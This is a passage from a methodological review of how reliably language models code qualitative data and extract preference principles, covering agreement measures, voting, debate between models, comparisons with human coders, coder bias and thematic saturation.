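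It can be hard to decide whether a principle about avoiding something applies. If neither response mentions recipe failures, both follow the principle about avoiding them equally well. Clifford and colleagues define such ties as "not applicable", but in their prompt they instruct the coder to answer "None" only if the rule cannot apply to either text, and to pick the better fit when uncertain. One model might reasonably abstain while another picks a response. A clearer instruction about ties might raise agreement without changing the principles.

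Coders would sometimes disagree even if a principle were perfectly worded. If two responses are almost equally detailed, careful coders may differ over which is more detailed. To separate close calls from unclear principles, researchers could ask coders how large the difference is, or test a principle on pairs where the difference is obvious.

### Repeated sampling, verification and discussion

Researchers have tried to make model coders more dependable with methods such as repeated sampling, self-checking and discussion between models. Most tests compare the results with human codes, so they show whether a method brings a model's codes closer to human ones, and only indirectly whether it makes two models agree.

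The simplest method is to ask the same model several times and take the majority answer. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of a procedure called Smart Coder. GPT-4.1 read 60 interview transcripts from mathematics teachers and scored each from 0 to 2 for evidence of four mathematical ideas. Taking the majority of ten answers raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.53 with a basic prompt, and from 0.60 to 0.61 with a prompt that also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

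Clarifying the scoring rules and examples helped more. The reasoning prompt had reached only 0.36 before this change. Majority voting made little difference to that version, and it lowered the basic version from 0.43 to 0.37.

The largest gain from voting was for the idea of covariance, where kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.49. But percentage agreement rose only from 93% to 97%, a difference of about two transcripts out of 60. Because nearly all the transcripts had the same score, those two had a large effect on kappa.

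How much voting would help with principles depends on how the instability is spread across pairs. Clifford and colleagues' figure of 80.5% agreement within a model fits two different situations. A model might have a usual vote on every pair and depart from it 11% of the time, in which case a majority of nine votes would remove nearly all the instability. Or it might be perfectly consistent on 61% of pairs and choose at random on the other 39%, where a majority would be as random as a single vote. Running the coder ten times on a few hundred pairs would show which description is closer.

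Ahtisham and colleagues had models check their own labels of tutors' remarks by rereading the definitions and examples, then keeping or revising each label. Average agreement with the reference labels (kappa) rose from 0.32 to 0.64. When a different model did the checking, it rose only to 0.44, and the effect depended on which models were paired. The paper is inconsistent about some pairings. It describes Claude's checks of GPT's labels as lowering agreement in one passage and improving it in another.

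The gain from self-checking is large, but the reference labels are an imperfect standard because Gemini helped produce them. One researcher and Gemini labelled all the remarks separately, and a second person chose between their labels in the 501 cases where they differed. Gemini's original labels must therefore match the reference on about 88% of remarks. Yet in the experiment, Gemini's unchecked labels did no better overall than those of the other models. Ahtisham and colleagues take this as a sign that the reference wasn't biased towards Gemini. It also suggests that Gemini labelled many remarks differently the second time, although both prompts included the definitions and examples.

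When a second model checks the first model's label and justification, their agreement is also poor evidence of reproducibility, because the second model isn't coding independently.

The same applies to discussion. Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) studied it with six fairly small open models in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*. Two copies of a model coded 579 segments of tutoring dialogue and debated their differences. If they kept disagreeing, a third copy decided. The researchers gave some copies assertive or empathetic personas and varied the temperature, which produced more than 77,000 coding decisions to compare with human codes.

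Discussion usually produced agreement without improving the coding. DeepSeek-R1's copies reached consensus in more than 99.9% of cases, but their final codes matched the human ones 90.0% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a single copy. The other five models did slightly worse after discussion, most clearly Llama, which fell from 85.5% to 81.6%. Borchers and colleagues also compared discussion with a single copy for each combination of model, code, personas and temperature. The difference was statistically significant in 70 of the 432 comparisons, and 65 of those 70 favoured the single copy. The other five all involved the same model and the same code, "Guiding Feedback".

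Discussion may have added so little because the models rarely gave reasons for their positions. Two of the researchers read 900 turns from the debate transcripts of the successful cases and found a reason in only about 80.

Repeated votes and debates may be more useful for finding unclear principles than for settling what they mean. Tang and colleagues recommend that a person review cases where the repeated answers are split. A developer with a list of principles could group the pairs with split answers by principle and check whether the same ambiguous word or missing exception explains the splits.

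## How language models compare with trained human coders

Two language models can agree about a principle because both make the same error in interpreting it. Researchers usually check for this by comparing a model's codes with those of trained human coders, and most treat the human codes as correct.

How closely language models agree with human coders depends heavily on what they have to judge. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a program called Muse on public datasets that people had already coded. Its kappa with the human codes was 0.71 for well-specified codes, and the errors came mainly from vague codes and missing context. *Leveraging large language models for thematic analysis* (Wen, Clough and Paton, 2025) used texts from Tearfund, a British charity. GPT-4o's kappa with human coders was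 0.61 to 0.65 for themes and above 0.90 for sentiment, but 0.01 or less for evidence of the charity's impact. A principle about a response's positive tone is probably closer to the sentiment task, and one about a "meaningful resolution" is probably closer to the impact task.

A low kappa between a model and human coders can mean that the model codes badly, that it reads the text differently but well, or that the human codes are poor. Matveyenko and colleagues rated the quality of their eleven datasets and gave three of them only 4 out of 10.

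### A blind comparison of people and models

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, asked which codes an expert would prefer if the expert didn't know who had assigned them. They used 2,560 messages from educators' conversations with an AI platform for schools. The codebook had 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning", and a message could receive several codes or none.

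Three people with backgrounds in education coded the messages. They first compared their results and settled borderline cases over three rounds. Five models also coded the messages, using the full codebook and definitions that the human coders had written.

To compare two sets of codes, Liu and colleagues used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of codes that both coders assigned divided by the number that at least one of them assigned:

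J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one coder assigns "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and another assigns "Grading" and "Learning Standards Alignment", they share one of the three codes assigned, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. Percentage agreement would be misleading with 72 codes. Two coders who assign two codes each and share none still agree that the other 68 are absent, which is 94% agreement, but their Jaccard overlap is 0.

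The human coders' overlap with one another averaged 0.52, while the models' overlap with the human coders averaged 0.30. By the usual standard, the models did much worse. But the human figure comes from only about 285 messages that all three people coded, and the coders' earlier discussions, which did not include the models, probably raised it.

An expert with a doctorate in education and school teaching experience then judged 855 pairs of code sets. Each pair showed two sets for the same message, in random order and without their sources. The expert could prefer either set, call both adequate or call neither adequate. In 555 pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert chose one in 515 of these pairs and preferred the human coding in 265, or 51.5%. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size (p = 0.537). The 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 56%,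 so either humans or models could still have a modest advantage.

An expert who chose at random would also have split the pairs about evenly. This one evidently didn't, because some models did much better than others:

| Model | Jaccard overlap with human coders | Share of decided pairs won against human coders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
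| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

The even overall result depends on which models the researchers included. Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 together won 171 of their 310 decided pairs (55%), while GPT-4o and Haiku won 79 of 205 (39%). GPT-4o may have lost many comparisons because it left 41% of the messages without any code, compared with 2% for the human coders.

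Liu and colleagues also combined all the decided pairs, including those between two models or two people, in a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each coder a score. The difference between two scores predicts how often the expert would prefer one coder to the other. Opus scored 0.351, the best human coder 0.288 and GPT-4o −0.524. On these scores, the expert would prefer Opus to the best human coder about 52% of the time and to GPT-4o about 71% of the time. A research team would lose more by choosing GPT-4o over Opus than by replacing its best human coder with Opus.

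The three models that overlapped most with people also did best with the expert. Overlap would therefore have helped a researcher choose between models, although it gave the wrong impression of how the better models compared with people.

### Codes on which people and models differed

For some codes, agreement between human coders was a poor guide to accuracy. The human coders overlapped fairly well on "ELA (English language arts) Skills Development", with a Jaccard index of 0.48. But when only one of the two sets in a pair contained this code, the expert endorsed it 61% of the time if a model had assigned it and 30% of the time if a person had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared too narrow an interpretation of the code.

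Excessive caution explains only half of the result. Overly cautious coders should usually be right when they do assign a code, but the expert also rejected most of the cases where the human coders assigned it. They may have understood the code differently, not just more narrowly.

The expert endorsed 86% of people's disputed uses of the code "Tiered Scaffolding" (adapting support to students' different levels), but only 27% of the models' disputed uses. The models had applied the code too freely. Recognising tiered scaffolding often requires inferring a teacher's unstated intention from a message.

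These figures for single codes are rough. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed pairs, and the expert chose between whole sets of codes, so the result for one code could depend on the others in its set. One expert made all the judgments, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a different expert might have sided with the human coders. Their results therefore show that human agreement and expert judgment can differ, but not that the human coders were wrong.

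Adding more models didn't replace human judgment either. Human coders had also assigned 12% of the codes that only one of the five models assigned, and 63% of the codes that all five assigned. Of the codes that people had used, 32% weren't assigned by any model. Random variation explains little of this disagreement, because the four models that coded the messages twice had kappas of 0.871 to 0.995 between their two rounds.

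The models also gave a confidence score for each code. For Opus, agreement with people rose from 17% at the lowest confidence to 83% at the highest. Gemini's scores were much less useful, since agreement hardly changed between scores of 0.5 and 0.9. A researcher could have people check only the low-confidence votes on a principle, but would first need to test whether that model's confidence predicts agreement with people.

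### Codes that models write themselves

Liu and colleagues' models applied codes that people had written, whereas a discoverer has to come up with its own. In *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, van den Berkmortel, Westra and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on both tasks, using 317 newspaper articles from 2020 to 2023 (about 276,000 words). Two researchers coded all the articles and discussed their differences until they agreed on a codebook. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro separately built their own codes and themes from the same articles.

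All three analyses started with praise for nurses in 2020 and moved on to exhaustion and conflicts over recognition. The researchers also found improvements in working conditions, which were missing from both models' initial codes. The analyses differed more on the final period, which the researchers and Gemini described as a new crisis of staff shortages and GPT-5 described as a "new normal" in which the newspaper paid less attention to the pandemic. GPT-5 had placed the shortages in an earlier theme, so part of the difference is in how it arranged the material.

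The evidence that the themes matched is fairly weak, because the team compared them by reading and reported no measure of overlap. The paper also gives two accounts of the "heroes" theme, which both models identified. The results section lists a human code called "Health care workers are heroes", used 47 times. In the discussion section, the researchers say they deliberately left the theme out because they had already studied the same articles for another project.

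For the second task, the two researchers and both models applied the human codebook to 31 of the articles. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.703 between the two researchers, 0.487 between the first researcher and GPT-5, and 0.507 between the first researcher and Gemini. The models assigned codes more often than the first researcher did (181 and 183 times, compared with 138). GPT-5 used the code "Nurses are (emotionally) exhausted" 38 times, while the first researcher used it 16 times.

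Some of this gap may arise because the researcher sometimes marked several sentences as one quotation where a model marked each separately. The second researcher had also helped write the codebook, which gave the human pair an advantage. But the models also made mistakes. Both coded a sentence about administrative work as a sign of nurses' exhaustion, so checking one model against the other would not have caught the error.

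*Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026) describes a smaller test. Four medical students spent an hour discussing an AI tool for practising clinical cases. Three other medical students, all new to qualitative coding, coded the transcript independently and then agreed on 49 codes. GPT-4o produced 137 codes from the same transcript. Two of the student coders compared these with their own list:

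| Judgment of GPT-4o's codes | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a human code | 43 | 31% |
| Reasonable alternative | 36 | 26% |
| Not reasonable | 58 | 42% |

GPT-4o also missed 21 of the 49 human codes, including most of those about the clinical skills that students practised.

The prompt probably caused some of the unreasonable codes. It required one to three codes for each of 48 excerpts, the shortest two words long, and GPT-4o came close to the maximum of 144. ICAI also has its discoverer propose principles for every preference pair, including pairs where the rater had no clear reason. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is well behind current models, so they may propose fewer unreasonable codes.

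When GPT-4o applied the students' codebook to the transcript, its mean kappa with their agreed codes was 0.71. They agreed on 96% of 2,352 decisions, but mostly that a code was absent. Both assigned a code in 94 cases, only the model did in 57, and only the students did in 28. They therefore agreed on 94 of the 179 cases where either assigned a code, a Jaccard overlap of 0.53. The students' codes were also imperfect. When the team reread several passages that only GPT-4o had coded as "excitement", many did have an excited tone.

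*Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (Jeldtoft and Yousef, 2026) used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to code Danish interviews about family life. Two experts rated how well the codes captured each segment on a five-point scale. Unlike the students, the experts didn't know which codes came from the model. The model's codes averaged 3.40 and those of three human coders averaged 3.13, but the experts rated only five segments, too few to show a real difference.

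The themes differed more clearly. The model produced 10 themes from 291 segments, while a human analyst produced 19. The model's largest theme contained 148 codes, and the analyst's largest contained 54. Wen and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's themes resembled human ones but tended to be too broad. If discoverers also tend to produce principles that are too broad, ICAI's ranking would strengthen that tendency, because the ranking favours principles that apply to many pairs.

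### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Random coding errors usually blur the differences between groups, but errors that depend on the group can create a difference that doesn't exist. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, looked for such errors in interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews.

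ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 assigned most of the codes too often. The ratio of secular to religious aspirations was about 1.2 to 1 in the sociologists' coding and about 3 to 1 in ChatGPT's. For many codes, the models' errors were related to characteristics of the interviewees, such as refugee status, gender and education. ChatGPT's codes suggested that parents were more likely to have low educational ambitions if their eldest child was a boy, but the sociologists' codes gave no evidence of this.

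A much simpler program trained on the sociologists' codes showed this kind of bias for only one of 19 codes. The experiment used the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which is long out of date, but Ashwin and colleagues kept their main conclusion when they published the paper in 2025.

The test counts every departure from the sociologists' codes as an error. If the sociologists interpreted refugees and hosts differently, a model that treated both groups alike would appear biased. Liu and colleagues' results make this more plausible but don't show that it happened here.

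Biased coding could distort comparisons between groups of raters, one of the proposed uses of principle lists. For example, a coder might more readily judge that "select the more respectful response" applies when a conversation is about religion. A group that talks about religion more often would then seem to care more about respect, even if its members chose between responses the same way as everyone else.

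Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Large Language Model Hacking* how often coding errors change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for half. Most of the wrong conclusions missed a real difference. Wrong conclusions were most common for results near the usual threshold of statistical significance, where the rate approached 70%.

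Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how closely people agreed on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion from the models. So two people agreeing on which response is more polite wouldn't show that a model's votes on that principle are safe to use.

Prompt choice accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, so careful wording offered little protection. But a researcher who tried a few prompts and models, then reported only the most convenient result, could find a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Anyone publishing percentages for a principle list should therefore choose the coder and prompt in advance, or report every combination they tried.

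Using only 100 human codes and no model codes reduced the false positive rate to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model codes without a statistical correction. But even with 1,000 human codes, the overall error rate was about 20%, probably because small samples miss real differences.

### Judges that are consistently wrong

Voting on a principle resembles the work of an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two responses is better. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 such judges on three public benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which records human preferences, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only 0.38 to 0.51.

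Chance agreement can't explain all of this gap between percentage agreement and kappa, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They estimate chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one-third. With 85% observed agreement, kappa would then be (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, far above the values they report. The percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, while the kappas apparently include them. If so, much of the disagreement concerned pairs where people saw no clear winner. Agreement on principles would be similarly inflated if a researcher counted only the pairs where a principle clearly applied.

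A judge can be perfectly stable without comparing the responses, for example by always picking the first one. Some judges were very stable but biased towards one position. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so it almost always repeated its verdict on the same pair. But responses in one position won about 69% of the time, even though each response appeared in both positions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reliability was 0.988 and the favoured position won about 63% of the time.

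Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the coders in Clifford and colleagues' study of principles. They presented the responses in both orders, which keeps any position bias from favouring one response overall, but a vote that depends on position still doesn't show which response fits the principle.

A judge's agreement with people on one benchmark was also a weak predictor of its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but came 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record which response is objectively correct. A model could therefore match people well on tone or helpfulness and still be unreliable on "select the more accurate response". Norman and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in the models that offer it, so some judges might do better in normal use.

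### Having people vote on principles

Language models cast the votes in the ICAI experiments by Findeis and colleagues and by Clifford and colleagues. The results do not show whether people given the same principles and preference pairs would vote the same way.

Agreement with human coders matters more for lists of principles than for many other kinds of coding, because developers read the principles and act on them. Liu and colleagues' expert sometimes judged a model's interpretation of a code to be better than the human one, and a researcher who only wants good codes can accept the model's version. But the percentage beside a principle will mislead a developer if the coder didn't read the principle's words in their ordinary sense.

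To test this, two or more people could vote independently on a sample of pairs, using only the principle and the instructions that the model received. How often they agree with each other would show whether the wording is clear enough for human readers, and how often the model agrees with them would show whether its votes reflect their understanding of the principle.

For a principle with 5% coverage, 100 random pairs would include only about five where it applies, so the researcher should add pairs flagged as relevant by the model or a person. If two people each voted on 100 pairs for each of 30 principles, they would cast 6,000 votes. That would take 100 hours at a minute per vote, and comparing two long responses can take longer. A developer could start with the few principles most likely to affect a decision.

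Even close agreement between models and people wouldn't prove that their votes are correct, since both can make the same mistake. Researchers can check votes about accuracy against established facts and ask several experts to judge other disputed votes without knowing who cast them. None of these checks would show why the raters made their choices.

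## Whether a principle list is complete

Coders can agree on every principle in a list even if it omits the reason behind a large share of the choices. Qualitative researchers usually check codebooks for similar gaps by testing for saturation, the point at which further data yield no new codes or no new understanding. The equivalent test for a principle list would be to read more preference pairs and see whether new principles still appear. An incomplete list can pass this test if the discoverer keeps proposing the same principles, or if the responses never differ in a way that would reveal a missing one.

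### Four kinds of saturation

The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced saturation in 1967 as a rule for deciding when to stop gathering data for a theory. Other researchers borrowed the word for different purposes, and Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, separate four meanings. Each has a rough counterpart in preference data:

| Kind | When researchers reach it | Counterpart in preference data |
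|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | More data no longer develop the categories of a theory | More pairs no longer change a principle's conditions and exceptions |
| Inductive thematic | New codes or themes stop appearing | The discoverer stops proposing new principles |
| A priori thematic | The data contain enough examples of codes fixed in advance | Every principle applies to enough pairs to test it |
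| Data | New data repeat what earlier data contained | The responses in new pairs differ only in familiar ways |

A list may be saturated in the sense that no new principles are appearing, yet still have few examples of some principles. For instance, a discoverer could stop proposing new principles after 200 pairs even though several of its principles apply to only three of those pairs.

Saunders and colleagues point out that saturation follows from a researcher's coding decisions, so it can't be an independent check on the quality of those decisions. A claim of saturation is also a prediction about data that nobody has examined, and the only way to test it is to examine more data. Saunders and colleagues found researchers who declared saturation and then held more interviews to confirm it.

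It is easy to keep looking for principles in preference data, because a discoverer often reads only part of the dataset. When Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI, the discoverer probably read only about 100 of the training pairs, one for each language-model call. A reason behind 1% of the choices would be missing from 100 random pairs about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

### A stopping rule

Some older measures of saturation divide the codes found so far by the total in the finished dataset. That fraction must reach 100% by the last interview, whatever the data contain. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, instead compare new themes with those from the first few interviews. The researcher chooses three numbers:

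- The base size is the number of interviews at the start whose themes form the denominator.
- The run length is the number of consecutive interviews in which the researcher then counts new themes.
- The new-information threshold is the percentage of new themes low enough to count as saturation.

Their worked example has a base size of four, a run length of two and a threshold of 5%:

| Interview | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
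|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New themes | 17 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first four interviews give 17 + 8 + 5 + 7 = 37 themes. Interviews 5 and 6 add seven more, or 19% of 37. Runs overlap, so the next one covers interviews 6 and 7, which add four themes, or 11%. Interviews 7 and 8 add one, or 3%, and the researcher stops. This gives saturation at "6+2" interviews, meaning six plus two to confirm. A threshold of zero would have required 12 interviews.

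Researchers still use the rule. *Shared Experiences in Post‐Rehabilitation COPD Care Management*, a study of people with chronic lung disease and their care managers, applied it with a base of four, a run of three and a threshold below 5%.

Guest and colleagues tested the rule on three sets of 40 to 60 interviews by drawing 10,000 random samples from each. With the 5% threshold, the median stopping point was between six and 12 interviews, depending on the dataset and settings. By then the researcher would have found only 62% to 83% of the codes in the full set. Even with a threshold of zero, the medians were 69% to 90%. The lowest shares came from the most varied dataset, interviews with women in Kenya and South Africa. (The sampling could draw the same interview twice, and a repeated interview adds no codes, so the rule probably stopped a little earlier than it would with fresh interviews.)

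A list can therefore meet the "less than 5% new information" threshold and still be far from 95% complete. The gap could well be larger for preference data, since a public leaderboard mixes far more subjects and users than an interview study. A researcher could still apply the threshold by treating each batch of, say, 50 pairs as an interview and counting the new principles it adds. This needs a fixed criterion for deciding when two principles match, because a looser criterion makes the count fall faster.

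### The objection that meaning never runs out

In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke object to the idea of saturation in reflexive research. In their view, meaning comes from a researcher's engagement with the data, so another reading can always produce new meaning. The analyst decides when to stop by judging whether the analysis serves its purpose, not by counting.

They accept that saturation is consistent with methods that use a fixed codebook, so this objection has limited force against a principle list offered as an audit. Their criticism of how those methods reach saturation is harder to dismiss. Broad codes about the obvious content of an interview saturate early because almost any new remark fits one of them. If the themes also come from the interviewer's questions, early saturation is "virtually inevitable".

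Hennink and colleagues distinguished between finding a code and understanding it. They found the range of common issues within the first nine of 25 interviews. They needed 16 to 24 interviews to fully understand some of the less common abstract codes, and did not fully understand others even after all 25.

New principles can stop appearing early in the same way. A discoverer may propose "select the clearer response" for the first pair, after which every preference for clarity counts as a repeat. But some raters may want shorter sentences, while others want fewer technical terms or an answer in the first line. Learning these differences could take hundreds of pairs, and the count of new principles would not rise as they were found.

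### When a language model runs out of codes

De Paoli and Mathis (2024), in *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric*, asked whether a language model's coding saturates. GPT-3.5-Turbo read interviews one at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, and proposed about 15 codes for each. After each interview, a second prompt had the model compare every new code with the codebook so far. A code was added only if the model judged that its idea was not already there.

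This procedure gives two running totals, one of all the codes proposed and one of the unique codes. Both grew in roughly straight lines, so the measure is the ratio of their slopes, which De Paoli and Mathis calculate as

slope ratio = unique codes / total codes

A ratio of 1 means that every code was new, and a ratio near 0 means that almost every code was a repeat.

| Interviews | Total codes | Unique codes | Slope ratio |
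|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with university teachers of data science | 135 | 53 | 0.39 |
| 39 with software engineers | 534 | 66 | 0.12 |

The engineers' interviews had the lower ratio, which was interpreted as stronger saturation. The ratio always starts at 1, because every code from the first interview is new, so datasets with more interviews tend to have lower ratios. But the engineers' ratio was also lower after only ten interviews.

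Neither dataset reached saturation in the ordinary sense, since the number of unique codes was still rising fairly steadily at the end. De Paoli and Mathis suggest that hundreds of valid codes may exist, so that 39 interviews hardly reduce the supply. They estimate the chance that 15 codes from one more interview include a new one as

1 − (66 / N)¹⁵

where N is the number of possible codes. If N is 90, the chance is already about 99%.

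However, their totals don't fit a large supply of equally likely codes. If the model had drawn its 534 codes evenly from 300 possibilities, it would have produced about 250 distinct codes instead of 66. It more likely proposed a small set of common codes repeatedly and occasionally added a rare one. In that case, a low ratio mostly reflects the common codes and is of little use for estimating how many rare ones remain.

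A model that repeats itself will therefore look saturated. In De Paoli and Mathis's extreme case, a model codes the same interview repeatedly and the ratio approaches zero. A discoverer that explained nearly every choice by clarity, detail or politeness would get a similar score, even if the raters had many other reasons.

Merging codes too readily has the same effect. If the second prompt treats "explains the risks" and "explains the steps" as one idea because both concern explanation, whichever comes second will never join the codebook. De Paoli and Mathis compared the embeddings of their 66 unique codes and found no exact duplicates. This checked for codes the model should have merged, but could not detect distinct codes among the 468 it had discarded. When Chen and colleagues merged the codebooks of human and machine coders, they found that the choice of merging rule matters a great deal.

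Some systems deliberately encourage the reuse of existing codes. *LOGOS* (2025) describes a method for building theories from qualitative data with a language model. For each item, the program collects up to 200 candidate codes and prompts the model to choose no more than 20, giving priority to reuse and marking any new ones. This makes sense for grouping similar items, but a count of new codes after this step would partly measure the effect of the prompt.

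*Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) reports that an off-the-shelf model produced no new codes after 15 participants, and a version with extra background knowledge levelled off after 10 to 15. In the human coding, frequent responses also saturated early, within 20 to 30 participants, but codes about the realism of a virtual-reality simulation required all 99 transcripts. The human coder had 11 detailed codes on that subject and the models had eight, so the models may have stopped finding new codes earlier partly because they coded less finely.

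A researcher could test whether a discoverer has stopped too soon by planting an uncommon reason in synthetic ratings. For example, the ratings could favor the response that names its sources in 3% of the pairs. If the discoverer stops finding new principles without having found one about sources, the saturation is false. The synthetic sets that Findeis and colleagues built for ICAI contained only common reasons.

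### How many principles improve the predictions

Clifford and colleagues measured how reconstruction accuracy changes as a list grows. They used majority vote as the executor because testing a language model at every length would have cost more. With ICAI+, accuracy hardly improved after 20 to 30 principles. On Chatbot Arena, it fell when the list grew longer, because weak principles began to outnumber better ones in the vote. They chose a list length of 30 principles.

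Adding weak principles to a list can make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose three principles apply to every pair and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote among them is right 78% of the time. Adding four principles that are right only half the time lowers this to 69%. A language-model executor might lose less accuracy, since it can ignore a weak principle, but the experiment didn't test this.

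The experiment doesn't establish that raters have about 30 reasons. The discoverer read no new pairs as the list grew, and each longer list drew on the same pool of 50 or 100 principles, so the experiment can show how many of those principles are useful but not which ones the discoverer missed. Clifford and colleagues also added the most helpful remaining principle at each step, which makes later gains smaller almost by design.

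A real reason for raters' preferences may also add little or nothing to accuracy. Suppose raters value both warmth and follow-up questions, and the warmer response nearly always includes a follow-up question. Once the list includes warmth, adding a principle about follow-up questions will hardly change any predictions, although a developer would want to know that raters value them.

Rare reasons affect overall accuracy even less. Suppose one reason decides 1% of the choices, and the existing list predicts 65% of those correctly. Adding a principle that predicts all of them correctly would raise overall accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, which is one or two pairs in a test set of 400. Chance variation in such a test set is several times larger. Yet those few pairs could all be conversations about self-harm, where a developer most needs to know what raters reward.

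### How rare reasons drop out

ICAI removes any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the training pairs. Clifford and colleagues used ICAI with a selection procedure that allowed rarer principles, and in 16 of their 18 configurations, at least half of the principles they selected fell below this minimum.

Many of those principles can be left out with little harm. In one AlpacaEval run, half of the selected principles each applied to no more than about two of the 520 training pairs. On average, the selected principles were right 88% of the time in the training pairs but only 59% of the time in the test pairs, so some of them probably fitted the training choices by luck.

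A minimum coverage requirement protects against coincidences, but it can't distinguish them from real reasons that seldom apply. If a principle applies to eight of 800 pairs and is right about six, random guessing would do at least as well 14% of the time. With 10,000 pairs, an equally rare principle would apply to about 100, and being right about 75 of them would be strong evidence against coincidence. Until researchers have that much data, they could publish rare principles separately and label them as untested.

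ICAI+ sets a lower minimum, but its early test can still remove a rarely applicable principle by chance. In most configurations, the published procedure requires a principle to apply to at least two of the first 51 pairs. A principle that applies to 3% of all pairs would fail this test more than half the time.

A principle list can also omit a reason because only a minority of raters hold it. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to bullet points, while the group overall strongly prefers bullet points. ICAI's ranking would therefore give "select the response written in paragraphs" a score below zero. The final list might include the majority's preference without showing that nearly a fifth of the raters have the opposite one.

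WIMHF sets no minimum coverage, but its 32 features can capture few rare differences. The average feature is active in about one pair out of eight, and a pattern found in one pair out of 500 hardly affects how well the autoencoder reconstructs the differences. The rarest example that Movva and colleagues print is a substantive answer to a question about abortion, which distinguishes the responses in 4% of PRISM pairs. They suggest allowing more active features per pair for long responses, which can differ in more ways.

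WIMHF found fairly specific preferences that ICAI missed, such as Community Alignment raters' dislike of luxury recommendations. Running both methods on the same ratings would be an easy way to look for omissions.

### Values on which the responses never differ

Some of what raters value is missing from the ratings before anyone extracts principles from them. Ratings cover only what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, so they can't show that raters care about a value if the paired responses never differ on it.

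The contrast between PRISM and Community Alignment shows how much a principle list can depend on the responses raters compare. In a PRISM pair, one response might discuss abortion while the other declines to, so the ratings can show how people react when a model avoids a topic. Refusing to express a personal opinion on a controversial topic lowered a response's predicted win rate by 14 percentage points.

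The responses in Community Alignment differ more in what they recommend, such as budget or luxury options. Raters favoured practical steps over advice about mindset by 17 points, but their ratings probably contain much less information about refusals.

The principle lists from the two datasets would probably differ even if the same people had rated both sets of responses. A difference between the lists is therefore not enough to show that the two groups of raters care about different things, though they may.

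Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't reveal a value that those ratings don't test. New principles would eventually stop appearing, and the researcher could correctly report saturation while an important value remained untested. Braun and Clarke mention a proposed alternative to saturation called information power, which depends on how much relevant information a sample holds. By that standard, a few hundred pairs that differ on the untested value are more informative than thousands that don't.

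The responses in a dataset may also differ on a value only where that value hardly matters. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues attribute this mainly to prompts where sustainability was irrelevant, since three-quarters of the raters described their politics as centre or left-leaning and so seem unlikely to oppose sustainability itself. These ratings can't show how the same people would judge an emphasis on sustainability where it is relevant, such as in advice about insulating a house.

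Developers can look for such gaps before they pay any raters, because WIMHF's first two steps use only the responses. If the responses lack an important difference, developers can change the prompts or models. The check covers only differences that the embeddings record and the 32 features capture.

Glaser and Strauss gave similar advice about interviews. In a passage that Saunders and colleagues quote, the researcher looks for groups that "stretch diversity of data as far as possible" before treating a category as saturated. For preference data, this would mean adding pairs in which one response refuses and the other answers, or in which only one mentions a relevant environmental harm. Researchers could also publish the differences they found between the responses alongside the principles. Readers could then distinguish values that had no detectable effect on the choices from values that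 the ratings never tested.

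## Whether predicting the ratings shows that the principles are right

A principle list can omit many reasons and still be right about the ones it includes. The usual evidence that it is right is prediction. If a model that has read the list can predict choices that nobody used in writing it, then the list must, it seems, have captured what drove the raters. This argument has three premises:

- The list predicts choices that played no part in its extraction.
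- The accuracy comes from the list and not from the executor.
- Only principles that drove the choices could make the predictions accurate.

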